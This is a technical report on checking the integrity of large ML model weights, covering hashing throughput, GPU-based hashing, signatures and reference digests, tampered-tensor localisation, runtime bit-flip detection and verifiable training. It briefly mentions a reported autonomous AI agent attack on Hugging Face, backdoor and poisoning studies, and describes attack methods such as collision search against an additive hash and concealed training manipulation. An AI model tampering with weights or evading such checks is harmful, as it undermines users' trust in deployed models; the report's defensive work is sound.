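To run a model on a GPU, a program normally reads the files from disk into main memory, then copies the weights to the GPU over a connection called PCIe. The files of one model often total several hundred gigabytes, according to Transparency.dev's *ML Model Signing* (2024). For a 400 GB model, the steps take roughly this long:

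| Step | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from a fast solid-state drive | 7 GB/s | 57 seconds |
| Copying to the GPU | 32 GB/s | 13 seconds |
| SHA-256 on one core | 1.1 GB/s | 6.2 minutes |
| BLAKE3 on one core | 2.1 GB/s | 3.2 minutes |
| SHA3-256 on one core | 0.38 GB/s | 18 minutes |
| komihash (not cryptographic) on one core | 15 GB/s | 27 seconds |

The hashing rates come from eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026), part of a long-running benchmark project. On the performance cores of an Intel Core 5 210H laptop processor, SHA-256 took 2.05 clock cycles per byte and BLAKE3 took 1.04. The table uses the listed clock speed of 2.2 GHz, but processors often run faster, and at 4.4 GHz the hashing times would halve.

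The copying rate is the PCIe 5.0 figure that Spoczynski and Melara (2025) give in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, although a full 16-lane connection can carry about twice as much. They put main memory bandwidth at about 100 GB/s, roughly 90 times what one core needs for SHA-256. The delay therefore comes from the hash function's sequential steps, not from fetching the data.

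BLAKE3's lead on a single core depends on the processor. On a 2023 Intel Core Ultra 5, eBASH measured 1.72 cycles per byte for BLAKE3 and 2.05 for SHA-256. On the efficiency cores of the Core 5 210H, SHA-256 was slightly faster, at 1.53 cycles per byte against 1.66. SHA-256 was also faster on short inputs, taking 2.15 cycles per byte for 1,536 bytes on the performance cores, while BLAKE3 took 3.57. A scheme that hashes many short rows separately may therefore gain nothing from BLAKE3.

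### Hashing while the model loads

A program that reads the whole 400 GB model and then hashes it with SHA-256 on one core takes about 430 seconds. If it hashes each piece while the drive reads the next, the total falls to about 373 seconds, the time for hashing alone. Seven cores running SHA-256, or four running BLAKE3, can keep up with the drive, so the check adds almost nothing to the 57 seconds of reading.

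Each tensor has its own hash in the digest D, so different cores can hash different tensors in parallel. One core can hash the largest tensor in Llama-3.1-8B, about 1.05 GB, in about a second, so there is little need to split the tensors. A model with much larger tensors needs the chunked method. For whole files, BLAKE3 can split the work across cores itself. The BLAKE3 documentation describes its multithreaded command-line program, b3sum, as an order of magnitude faster than sha256sum on typical desktop hardware.

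The program should hash the same bytes that it passes to the model. If it hashes a file and then reopens it to load the weights, someone can replace the file in between, which is called a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack. Memory-mapped files, which many loaders use, carry a similar risk because the operating system may discard part of the file from memory and read it from disk again. The program can avoid this by copying each piece into private memory before hashing it. It should also wait for the final comparison before running the model, even though the weights are already loaded.

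### Sentry: hashing on the GPU

Hashing on the CPU doesn't help when the weights bypass it, as they can with NVIDIA's GPUDirect, which moves data from storage straight into GPU memory. Sentry, which Gan and Ghodsi presented in October 2025, hashes the weights after they reach the GPU, so it can also check a model that is already loaded.

Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes by default and has one GPU thread hash each block. A second program on the GPU then combines the digests in a Merkle tree. Each group of up to 512 threads reduces as many as 1,024 digests to one, so the roughly 790,000 blocks of the language model GPT2-XL need only two rounds. Users can choose SHA-256, SHA3 or BLAKE2b for the tree, or use an additive hash instead.

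PyTorch keeps each tensor in one continuous stretch of GPU memory but scatters the tensors around it. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of dealing with this:

- The coalesced layout copies all the tensors into one buffer and hashes that. It needs room for a second copy of the model, so on a 48 GB GPU it can't handle a model much larger than 24 GB.
- The per-layer layout builds a separate tree for each tensor, then combines the roots. It is the only layout that produces tensor digests.
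- The in-place layout leaves the tensors where they are. A lookup table gives each thread the address and size of its block, so one launch covers the whole model. The last block of a tensor may be shorter than the rest.

The memory that each layout needed on top of the model varied widely:

| Model | Weights | Tensors | Coalesced | Per-layer | In-place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 60 million | 932 | 270 MB | 2 MB | 4 MB |
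| BERT | 109 million | 199 | 538 MB | 4 MB | 4 MB |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 149 | 1,077 MB | 8 MB | 6 MB |
| VGG19 | 143 million | 38 | 1,077 MB | 8 MB | 6 MB |
| GPT2-XL | 1.61 billion | 581 | 8,623 MB | 54 MB | 54 MB |

At four bytes each, the weights of GPT2-XL would take only about 6,400 MB. The figure of 8,623 MB exactly matches the size of a 2³³-byte buffer plus a 32-byte digest for each of its blocks, so the program probably rounds the buffer up to a power of two.

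The in-place layout was the fastest in most tests. With a Merkle tree on an RTX A6000 GPU, its speedup over the CPU baseline ranged from 11 times (GPT-2 with SHA-256) to 269 times (GPT2-XL with SHA3). The coalesced layout was slightly slower because of the copying. Across all three layouts, the speedup for SHA-256 ranged from 1.1 to 30 times. The A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52.4 times for GPT2-XL with SHA-256. All four types of GPU tested produced identical digests.

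The per-layer layout was usually the slowest, especially for ResNet152, an image model. It took longer there than on VGG19, which has 2.4 times as many weights but only 38 tensors. In PyTorch's version of ResNet152, 775 of the 932 tensors belong to batch normalisation, and none of them is larger than one block. With the per-layer layout, the GPU has to start a separate job for each of these tensors, and a single thread does all the hashing while thousands of others are idle. The in-place layout hashes all the small tensors at the same time as the large ones.

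Signing adds little time. It took 9 milliseconds with one digest for the whole model and 38 milliseconds with a digest for each of ResNet152's tensors.

Sentry also checks training data as it loads. It hashes each image or text sample and adds the result to a running total, so shuffling the samples doesn't affect the digest. For the image dataset CIFAR-10 in batches of 32, authentication took 13% of the data-loading time with Sentry and 41% with the CPU version.

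### How far the Sentry results extend

The largest speedups are due in large part to the baseline. CPUs have instructions for SHA-256 but not for SHA3, which makes a SHA3 baseline easier to beat. The baseline also hashes sequentially on a machine with 64 cores, and hashing chunks on all of them could close much of the gap. According to Gan and Ghodsi's conference slides, the CPU took 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL with SHA3. At eBASH's rate for SHA3-256, one core running at 4.5 GHz would hash the model's 6.4 GB in about 8 seconds. The processors and software differ, but the comparison suggests that the baseline was slow.

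Even so, 26 seconds divided by 269 is about a tenth of a second, or 66 GB/s. At that rate per GPU, eight GPUs holding 50 GB each could check a 400 GB model in under a second. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters and fitted easily on one GPU. It also leaves out the time to read the model from disk. Hashing on the GPU would help a lot with rechecking a running model every hour, but it would gain little over hashing on seven cores when the model is loaded from an ordinary drive through the CPU.

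Gan and Ghodsi's printed algorithms hash only the tensors' bytes, without names, dtypes or shapes, so they can't detect a changed shape. They also can't detect a swap of two tensors' names if the program reads the tensors in file order. If it reads them from a model that PyTorch has already built, the swap changes the order of the data and therefore the digest. The per-layer layout offers some protection, because the signed record in Gan and Ghodsi's slides has a name beside each digest. Hashing each tensor's header and name as well, as D does, would fix these problems with almost no extra computation.

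Sentry's additive hash also has a problem with order. The paper's text describes hashing each block with its own index, but the printed algorithm for the optimised per-layer version uses the layer's index instead. Software that followed the algorithm literally would not detect blocks being rearranged within a tensor. For example, each row of a 4096 by 4096 float32 matrix fills exactly two blocks, so swapping two rows would leave the sum unchanged. Hashing both indices with each block would prevent this.

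The additive digest is also too short. Gan and Ghodsi set its length to 64 bytes, compared with 2,048 for Facebook's LtHash. At 64 bytes, an attacker could alter one block of GPT2-XL and then look for harmless changes to the others that restore the original sum. Flipping the lowest bits of 32 weights gives over four billion variants of a block. The standard generalised birthday attack should find a match if the attacker tries about 50 million variants of each of 524,288 blocks. This takes roughly 2^45 hashes, which is feasible on a small cluster of GPUs. Sentry's Merkle trees are a better choice for users who need to detect tampering.

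### Intel Labs' estimates for larger models

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs target models of 100 GB or more. Their framework runs SHA-256 and SHA-384 on Intel GPUs, with code written in SYCL, a programming standard that also supports other makers' GPUs. If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the framework loads one chunk, hashes it and frees the memory before loading the next. It then builds a Merkle tree from the chunk digests. With several GPUs, each can hash its own part of the model.

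Most of the performance figures are estimates. Spoczynski and Melara say that checking a 100 GB model takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU. Elsewhere, they estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 GB, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. Based on eBASH's rate for SHA-256, a 2.2 GHz CPU would take 93 seconds to hash 100 GB, which is closer to the second CPU estimate than the first.

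They also mention a latency of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That would require a throughput of over 1,000 GB/s, but just copying a gigabyte to the GPU takes about 31 milliseconds at their own figure for PCIe. They argue that the final limit is memory bandwidth, which is up to 3,000 GB/s on the best GPUs. Sentry reached 66 GB/s on a GPU with a memory bandwidth of 768 GB/s, so real programs probably reach other limits long before that one.

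Their empirical results show how hashing time scales but don't include any actual times. Throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of models hashed at once, until the GPU was fully occupied at around 100 to 1,000 models. For a single model, the time rose in proportion to its size. These results support hashing on GPUs in general, but they aren't enough to predict how long a 400 GB model would take.

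The framework is meant to prevent changes to the model between the check and its use, but the printed PyTorch example allows them. It reads the file and hashes it on the GPU, then calls PyTorch's loader, which reads the file from disk again. The example also marks the model as verified after computing a hash but before comparing it with anything, and it checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys. Protection against tampering inside the GPU depends on Intel TDX Connect, a planned hardware feature for extending a CPU's protected environment to the GPU.

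### Reusing digests of unchanged tensors

Spoczynski and Melara suggest keeping the digests of parts that haven't changed between versions of a model. This saves time only if a program can identify unchanged tensors without hashing them. A training program that froze certain layers can reuse the digests of their tensors when it computes a new reference digest. A program that loads the model later has no record of which tensors changed, and it can't rely on file dates.

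A server that keeps one base model in memory and switches between adapters can check the base model once when it starts, then hash only each new adapter. A 200 MB adapter takes about 0.2 seconds with SHA-256 on one core, compared with over six minutes for a 400 GB base. This assumes that nothing has altered the base in memory since the check, so a cautious operator would hash it again from time to time.

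A program must still hash files that are stored under their digests, because an attacker can overwrite a file without changing its name. Spoczynski and Melara write that such storage makes tampering immediately detectable, since changed data would have a different address, but the mismatch appears only when a program hashes the contents again. Saving a record that a file passed its check does not remove this need either, because, as they acknowledge, the record can go out of date and attackers may target it.

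### Fast hashes for accidental errors

A non-cryptographic hash is useful for repeated checks when the only concern is faulty hardware. At eBASH's rate, komihash is about 14 times as fast as SHA-256, so one core could recheck 400 GB in main memory in under half a minute. A program can compute both hashes while it loads the model. Once the SHA-256 digest matches the reference, it keeps the komihash value to check for memory errors later.

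If seven cores can already run SHA-256 as fast as the drive supplies data, switching to komihash would free six of them but wouldn't make the model load any sooner. Unless the freed cores have other work to do, there is no reason to give up SHA-256's protection against tampering.

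## Checking a digest and tracing a mismatch

A computed digest is useful only when compared with a reference digest that the user has good reason to trust. Much of a check therefore consists of establishing where the reference came from, who signed it and which version of the model it describes.

### The steps of a check

1. Obtain the reference digest through a channel that someone who can alter the model can't also alter.
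2. Check that the signer is one the user has decided to accept, then check the signature.
3. Check that the signed record names the intended model and version, and a hashing scheme that the program supports.
4. Recompute the digest under that scheme, from the same bytes that the program will load.
5. Compare the whole digest with the reference.
6. Refuse to load the model if the two differ or if any earlier step failed.

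The order of step 2 follows *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. A valid signature shows only that the holder of some key signed the record, and an attacker can sign an altered model with their own key. The command that Maruseac and colleagues give for verifying a Sigstore signature therefore takes the expected identity as an argument. CoSAI recommends listing the accepted identities in a deployment policy. The policy can also include rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle files, the older PyTorch format that can run code while loading.

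Step 3 prevents a rollback, in which an attacker supplies an old release with a known flaw. The old release has a genuine signature and a matching digest, so a verifier can detect the substitution only by checking the version. The reference verifier in *BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models, uses a signed manifest that ties the digests to one approved revision.

The program has to treat a missing signature as a failure, since otherwise an attacker could avoid the check by deleting the signature file. The program should also compare the digests, because people tend to compare only the first few characters, which an attacker can match.

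CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it, because someone may alter the stored copy in between. Hubs often offer one model in several file formats, and CoSAI allows users to check only the files they need. This is safe as long as the loader can't fall back on an unchecked file.

### Where to keep the reference digest

A digest on the same web page as the download link is a weak reference, because an attacker who breaks into the site may be able to replace both. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reports one such breach, of Hugging Face's production systems. A company that checks its own models can keep the digests on a separate system with different administrators. If a publisher offers no digest, a user can compute one at the first download, but it will reveal only changes made after that.

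A digital signature lets a publisher distribute the digest with the model. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, even if the file came from an untrusted mirror. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has included an OMS signature with every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model only for users who verify the signature and know which signer to expect, although CoSAI argues that it eliminates this risk "completely".

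Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign altered models until someone notices the theft. Sigstore reduces this risk with short-lived certificates. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links a new key to the signer's identity. After signing, the signer no longer needs the key.

Sigstore also records each signing in a transparency log, a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove or change them without detection. If a thief takes over the signer's account and signs an altered model, the log records that signing but doesn't prevent it. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch the log for uses of their identity that they don't recognise. Users who verify the altered model before the signer notices will still accept it.

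A blockchain can serve the same purpose. Ali and Cassioli store each model's root in a contract on a public blockchain, together with the file name, the hashing scheme, the owner's address and the time. They prefer this to a transparency log because there is no log operator to trust, although the owner has to pay a transaction fee for each record.

Anyone can add a record to the contract, so finding a root there doesn't show that the model's real publisher added it. Ali and Cassioli therefore tell users to get the owner's address from a separate trusted source, such as the organisation's website. The address plays the same role as a signer's public key, and must likewise come through a channel the attacker doesn't control. Most publishers can get what they need from a signature and a transparency log, using existing tools.

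### Ali and Cassioli's test of localisation

Ali and Cassioli's system also finds which tensor has changed. It reads the header of a safetensors file and makes one leaf for each tensor. For an 8 × 8 float32 tensor named attn.weight, the program hashes the 256 bytes of data, puts the text "tensor:attn.weight:F32:[8,8]:" before the result and hashes the combination. Changing the name, dtype, shape or data therefore changes the leaf.

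They tested the system on three synthetic models and compared it with a Merkle tree over 1 MB chunks of the file. For each model, they ran eight trials, each time adding one to a randomly chosen byte of tensor data:

| Tensors | File size | Time to build tensor tree | Time to build chunk tree | Ratio | Tensors left to inspect with chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 KB | 1.6 ms | 0.5 ms | 3.3 | 5 |
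| 20 | 526 KB | 4.7 ms | 1.2 ms | 4.1 | 20 |
| 80 | 1.94 MB | 16.5 ms | 2.9 ms | 5.7 | 40.5 on average |

The tensor tree identified the right tensor in all 24 trials. Ali and Cassioli point out that the design guaranteed this result, because every tensor has its own leaf, so the trials mainly show that the software works. In harder tests, the system also identified two tensors altered at once and a tensor converted from float32 to float16. It reported a renamed tensor under its new name but did not detect that only the name had changed.

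These ratios probably don't apply to large models. In all three cases, the tensor tree took about 0.2 milliseconds longer per tensor than the chunk tree, which suggests a fixed overhead for starting each hash. That overhead matters here because the tensors held only 2 to 50 KB each. If it stayed the same, a model with 300 tensors would take about 0.06 seconds longer, regardless of its size in gigabytes. This is an extrapolation, since no file in the tests was larger than 2 MB.

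*BadEngram* reports a test on a full production model. Its verifier accepted the signed checkpoint. After the researchers altered six tensors, the verifier rejected the checkpoint and identified exactly those six.

The root alone can show that a model has changed, but not where. To locate the change in Ali and Cassioli's prototype, the user has to download an authentic copy, confirm that its root matches the blockchain record, and compare the two trees. Ali and Cassioli plan to publish one 32-byte digest per tensor, which would avoid the download. They concede that a signed flat list would do the same job, though they didn't test one.

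Someone who only needs a correct model can download it again. Localisation matters more when people have already used the altered copy. Ali and Cassioli give the example of a company that trained a model on altered data. If only two labels were changed, a little retraining may be enough, but thousands of altered labels would call for a full investigation.

### Reading the pattern of mismatches

To diagnose a mismatch, the user needs a reference list with each tensor's name, dtype, shape and tensor digest t. The signature should cover this whole list, because the model digest D confirms only the names and tensor digests. The dtype and shape are inputs to t, but someone could change their listed values without affecting D.

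A program can then compare the reference list with a new one:

```
compare(old, new):              # each maps a name to (dtype, shape, t)
    missing ← names only in old
    added   ← names only in new
    changed ← names in both lists whose records differ
    renamed ← pairs (a, b) with a in missing, b in added
              and old[a] = new[b]
    return missing, added, changed, renamed
```

If someone renames a.bias to a.bias2 in the toy model, the program finds one missing name and one added name with identical records, because t leaves out the name. In a model with many identical tensors, such as biases that are all zero, a renamed tensor may have more than one possible match.

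Common changes produce these patterns:

| Change | Pattern in the tensor list | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Re-saving the same tensors | Every record and D match, although the file digest differs | None for the weights, but check the other contents of the file |
| Converting the dtype | Names and shapes match, but the dtype and digest of every converted tensor differ | Convert an authentic copy the same way and compare the digests |
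| Renaming a tensor | One name is missing, and a new name has the same record | Check which name the loader expects |
| Resizing the vocabulary | The embedding matrix, and any separate output matrix, has a new digest and a different number of rows | Compare row digests, and check the tokeniser and configuration |
| Flipping one bit | One digest differs, while its name, dtype and shape match | Compare row or chunk digests, then the numbers themselves |
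| Replacing a layer | Most or all digests under one prefix, such as model.layers.7, differ | Look for the new digests in the lists of other models |

In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing a layer changes up to nine of the 291 tensor digests, and resizing the vocabulary changes two. If the developer only added tokens at the end, all the old row digests will still match. If a replaced layer came from another release of the same model, its digests will appear in that release's list.

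You can't tell from the table whether a mismatch came from an accident or an attack. Suppose one bit of the 5 in b.weight flips. If it is the lowest bit, the number becomes about 5.0000005 and the output barely changes. If it is the highest bit of the exponent, the number becomes about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁸, and the output for (1, 1, 1, 1) falls from (26, 63) to (21, 43). In both cases, only the tensor digest of b.weight changes, as it would if an attacker rewrote the whole matrix.

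A useful first test is to hash the file again. If the new digest matches the reference, the first mismatch probably came from a read or memory error, and the hardware needs checking. If every tensor has a different digest but the same dtype and shape, the file may contain another version of the model, or the two programs may follow different hashing rules. Running both programs on the toy model will show whether they produce the same digests.

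The user should do all this without running the model or loading any pickle file, and should keep the altered file as evidence.

### What a match does not show

A match shows only that the weights are the ones the signer hashed, and they could have been poisoned before then. CoSAI notes that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. *BadEngram* lists cases its verifier misses, including malicious files signed at the source and compromised signing systems.

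CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, to shorten the period in which an insider could alter it unnoticed. If the two signed digests match, nobody has changed the weights between the two signings.

A digest of the tensors also leaves out the rest of the model file. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious models. In the main campaign, the attackers used the chat template and the space after the last tensor, neither of which affects a tensor digest. A digest of the whole file covers both, but here it would only have confirmed that users had received the attackers' own file.

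A digest of the weights also doesn't cover code. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in a popular image-generation library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. The weights in such a repository could be an exact copy of a trusted model's, so their digest would match.

### Detecting bit flips while the model runs

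A check at load time can't detect changes that happen in memory afterwards. Bits in memory sometimes flip by accident, and an attacker who can run programs on the same hardware may be able to flip them with Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. In *GPUHammer* (2025), one flipped bit in a float16 weight reduced an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. Error-correcting memory repairs many flips, but OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, warned that it is not a complete defence on some NVIDIA workstation GPUs. NVIDIA advises combining it with other protections and monitoring the errors it reports.

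The simplest response is to hash the weights in GPU memory again at regular intervals. Sentry took about a tenth of a second to do this for GPT2-XL. A cryptographic digest detects every flip still present at that moment, but the model may have been giving wrong answers since the previous check. The digest also doesn't detect errors in the GPU's calculations.

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) was an early attempt to check weights during every run of a model. To save time, it hashes only the layers in which a flipped bit would do the most damage, and it keeps just an 8-bit hash of each. It computes this with the Pearson hash, which uses a table T of the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. For each byte x, the program replaces the current hash value h with T[h XOR x].

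Changing one byte always changes the final hash, because each step is reversible. If an attacker changes two or more bytes, the effects cancel out with probability 1 in 256, leaving the hash the same. An attacker who knew the table and the order of the bytes could choose changes that cancel out, so the user keeps the order secret.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran 50 attacks on each of six image models with 8-bit weights. Hashing between one and five layers detected every attack and added less than 1% to the running time. However, they used an existing attack that searches for the most damaging bits and isn't designed to avoid the hashed layers. The check would miss a flipped bit in any layer it doesn't hash.

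In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) check a language model without hashing its weights. Their program runs a fixed test input through the model and compares the final output tensor with a stored copy. They injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten models. With a 200-token input, the test detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips and added 1% to 7.7% to the running time. The abstract gives a detection rate above 94%, but five of the ten models fell below that. A 1,000-token input raised detection to between 96.8% and 99.9% and the added running time to between 3.5% and 28.9%.

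Most of the missed flips were in low-order bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. The test also detected every attack in a trial of two published methods that flip 5 to 25 bits. It can reveal errors in caches and arithmetic, which a digest of the weights can't. But like any test of outputs, it depends on the input. If a model has a separate embedding matrix, a 200-token input uses at most 200 of its rows, so a flip in any other row doesn't affect the result. The comparison also requires the GPU to repeat the calculation exactly, and changing the software or batch size can alter the rounding.

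After a mismatch, the same program can find the altered weights and restore them by solving linear equations from stored reference data. This data takes up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model, and the repair was over 100 times faster than reloading.

Other methods monitor the hardware or the calculation. *BARE-AI* (2026) uses the hardware's built-in performance monitors and detected up to 98% of attacks on image models without reading the weights. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes a checksum for matrix multiplication. Suppose layer a of the toy model receives the inputs (5, 0, 7) and (1, 1, 1). Before the bias is added, its outputs are (26, 62) and (6, 15), which sum to (32, 77). Multiplying the sum of the inputs, (6, 1, 8), by the same weights also gives (32, 77). A difference between the two totals would reveal an arithmetic error, but an altered weight would go unnoticed because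 both calculations would use it. Checking every multiplication this way also requires extra memory access and changes to many GPU programs.

Language models also keep intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache, and servers may reuse them for several users whose prompts begin the same way. A flipped bit there can affect all of those users even though the weights are still correct. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each cache block when it is complete and checking the hash every time the block is reused. If the hash doesn't match, the server discards the block and recomputes it.

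Specialised hardware could check the weights each time they leave memory. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret key to hide a 36-bit check in the lowest bits of each group of 512 four-bit weights. A circuit between the memory and the processor verifies the checks as the data arrives. Calculation can begin after the early checks pass, but the results stay on the chip until a 128-bit tag for the whole 8 KiB segment also passes. In simulations of the circuit, this added 0.41% to the time taken to read the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

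*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) is designed to repair bit flips as well as detect them. It applies an error-correcting code to the high-order bits of the most sensitive layers and hides the correction data in the low-order bits of other layers. In tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal with up to 12% of bits flipped. The tests assumed the errors affected only the protected layers and left the correction data intact.

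Both hardware methods alter the weights to hide data in them, so the model no longer matches the publisher's original digest. The operator has to verify the original model first, then embed the checks and compute a new reference digest. Qi and colleagues assume a separate key for each device, so every device would hold slightly different weights and need its own reference digest.

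## Hashing successive states to check training and inference

A check at load time doesn't show how the weights were produced. A trainer who publishes a digest of every checkpoint commits to one training history. Someone else can later confirm that two consecutive checkpoints match their digests, then repeat the training from the first and see whether it produces the second. Similar methods can check a single inference run.

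### A signed record of training

At Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, proposed a record of this kind. It covers:

- the network's architecture and the order of its weights
- the training method, including the optimiser, its settings and the random seeds
- the number and digest of every item in the training data
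- for each checkpoint, the number of steps so far, the weights, any optimiser state, and the numbers of the training items used before the next checkpoint

The trainer combines all this in a hash tree and signs the root. To check one stretch of training, another party verifies the signature and uses inclusion proofs to confirm that the record contains the list of training items and the checkpoints from the start and end of the stretch. They then check the items against their recorded digests, rerun the training steps from the first checkpoint and compare the result with the second. The trainer has to disclose only the data for that stretch.

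The digests prevent the trainer from changing the record afterwards, for example by replacing a poisoned training item with a harmless one before an audit. They don't show that the recorded data was harmless. Berghoff notes that someone still has to search the data for poisoned items, and that the available methods are unreliable against sophisticated attacks.

Storage is the main overhead. Berghoff's example is a network with 2²⁷ weights, which take up about 512 MB per checkpoint. The suggested tree has a digest for every 16 weights, which adds about 273 MB. Anyone who repeats the training needs the whole checkpoint anyway, so a single 32-byte model digest would serve the same purpose as the tree. Berghoff also allows for optimiser state the size of the weights, but Adam's state is twice that size. With Adam, 2,500 checkpoints would take up about 3.8 TB even without the tree.

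### The odds of escaping a sampled check

Repeating the whole training run costs about as much as the original, so Berghoff suggests repeating only a random sample of the transitions between checkpoints. The trainer must not know in advance which ones the other party will choose. If there are m transitions, the trainer has falsified a of them and the other party checks v, the probability that the trainer escapes is:

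p = (1 − a/m) × (1 − a/(m − 1)) × … × (1 − a/(m − v + 1)) ≈ e^(−av/m)

Each factor is the chance that one more pick misses every falsified transition. For m = 2,500, v = 50 and a = 5, the first factor is 0.998 and the others are slightly smaller. Their product is about 0.904, so repeating 2% of the training has only about a 10% chance of exposing the trainer. To raise that chance to 95%, the other party would have to repeat about 1,130 transitions, or 45% of the training.

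Sampling works better against widespread cheating. Jin and colleagues, who use it to audit cloud fine-tuning, calculate that if the provider has falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking 1% of the blocks gives a 65% chance of detection. But they expect a rational attacker to concentrate the changes in as few blocks as possible.

Berghoff describes a way to do that, in which the trainer records an ordinary number of steps for one transition but runs many more, all on poisoned data. In the example above, a trainer who falsifies only that transition escapes 98% of the time. The other party could check transitions with unusually large weight changes more often, but the trainer could respond by altering neighbouring checkpoints to spread out the change. That falsifies more transitions, so a random check is more likely to find one.

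### Finding the first disputed step

An auditor who has the compute to repeat the entire training run doesn't need to sample. But if the auditor gets a different model, a third party has to decide who is right, preferably without training the model a third time. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) solves this with a binary search. The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints with SHA-256 and build a Merkle tree from the digests. If the roots differ, the two parties work down the trees until they find a matching checkpoint followed by one that differs.

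Suppose nine checkpoints have digests D₀ to D₈, and the parties agree on D₀ but not on D₈. They compare D₄, which matches, then D₆, which differs, then D₅, which matches. A judge can then repeat the training from checkpoint 5 to checkpoint 6. With a million checkpoints, the search takes about 20 comparisons.

The method is called optimistic because the client accepts the model unless someone challenges it. It detects cheating only if at least one honest auditor repeats the work. The judge uses the digests to find the disputed interval, but only repeating the calculation shows which party was wrong.

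*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows a dispute down to one operation, such as a single matrix multiplication. A client gives the same job to two or more providers and calls in a referee if their results differ. Hashing every training step would be slow. Hashing the weights and Adam state of Llama-8B took about 15 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 chip, so doing it after each of 10,000 steps would take about 42 hours.

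Verde therefore starts with widely spaced checkpoints. Each provider sends the referee N digests, and the referee finds the first interval in which they diverge. The providers then repeat the training in that interval with N checkpoints spaced more closely, and continue until the interval is a single step. Binary search would require fewer digests, but Arun and colleagues find it more efficient to send all N in one round, since N is below 100 in practice. With N = 20, each provider repeats at most about 5% of the training and stores 640 GB of weights for Llama-8B. With N = 100, the repeated part falls to about 1%, but the weights take 3.2 TB.

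For the disputed step, each provider lists every operation with the digests of its input and output tensors. These records are the leaves of a Merkle tree whose root is the checkpoint digest from the first phase, so a provider can't switch to different records halfway through. The referee then looks for the first record that differs.

To settle a dispute over the toy model's output, the referee has to compute only one layer. Suppose two providers run the model on (1, 1, 1, 1), and one reports (26, 63) and the other (26, 62). Their digests match for layer b's output, (5, 0, 7), but differ for layer a's output. The referee obtains (5, 0, 7) and layer a's weights and bias, checks them against the agreed digests, and computes layer a, which gives the correct answer, (26, 63).

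If every provider cheats in the same way, there is no dispute. If they cheat in different ways, the referee rejects all but one and accepts that provider's wrong result.

### Why honest runs produce different digests

These searches assume that two honest parties produce identical bytes, but they often don't. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order, as when summing repeated entries in a sparse tensor. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in that order in float32 gives 0.2, but adding −0.1 last gives about 0.20000002. The two results differ only in their last two bits, but their SHA-256 digests are unrelated.

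Different types of GPU add numbers in different orders because each type divides a large calculation among thousands of threads in its own way. Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights from repeated runs on one type of GPU, but across three types the weights diverged during training, even with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. A client could require the auditor to use the same type of GPU as the trainer, but that would rule out many potential auditors.

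### Recording rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues calculate in 64-bit floating point and round the results to 32 bits after each layer to remove small differences between GPUs. This fails when two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the target format had only whole numbers, one GPU's 2.499 would become 2 and another's 2.501 would become 3.

The trainer therefore keeps a log of rounding decisions. If the trainer gets 2.499 and the auditor gets 2.501, the trainer records "down" and the auditor also rounds down to 2. Copying every decision would cause errors, because if the trainer gets 2.999 and the auditor gets 3.001, both should round to 3, but copying the trainer's "up" would give the auditor 4. The trainer records a direction only for results close enough to a rounding boundary, and marks the rest "ignore".

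With this log, different GPUs produced identical weights in full training runs of the image model ResNet-50 and in fine-tuning of the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. For ResNet-50, the log took up 96 MB per step after compression, about as much as the model's weights, so the full run of about 78,000 steps would need 7.5 TB. The auditor needed only about 25 of the roughly 456 million entries in each step, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

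A dishonest trainer can choose the rounding directions that lead to a preferred model. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives little control, because all the possible models come from the agreed data and settings. Arun and colleagues object that the differences between GPUs are not guaranteed to stay within the extra bits.

### Fixing the order of operations

Arun and colleagues instead rewrite the operations so that every GPU adds numbers in the same order. Each element of a matrix product is a sum, and different threads can compute different elements in parallel without affecting the result. Their library, RepOps, keeps that parallelism but makes each thread add the terms of its sum one after another.

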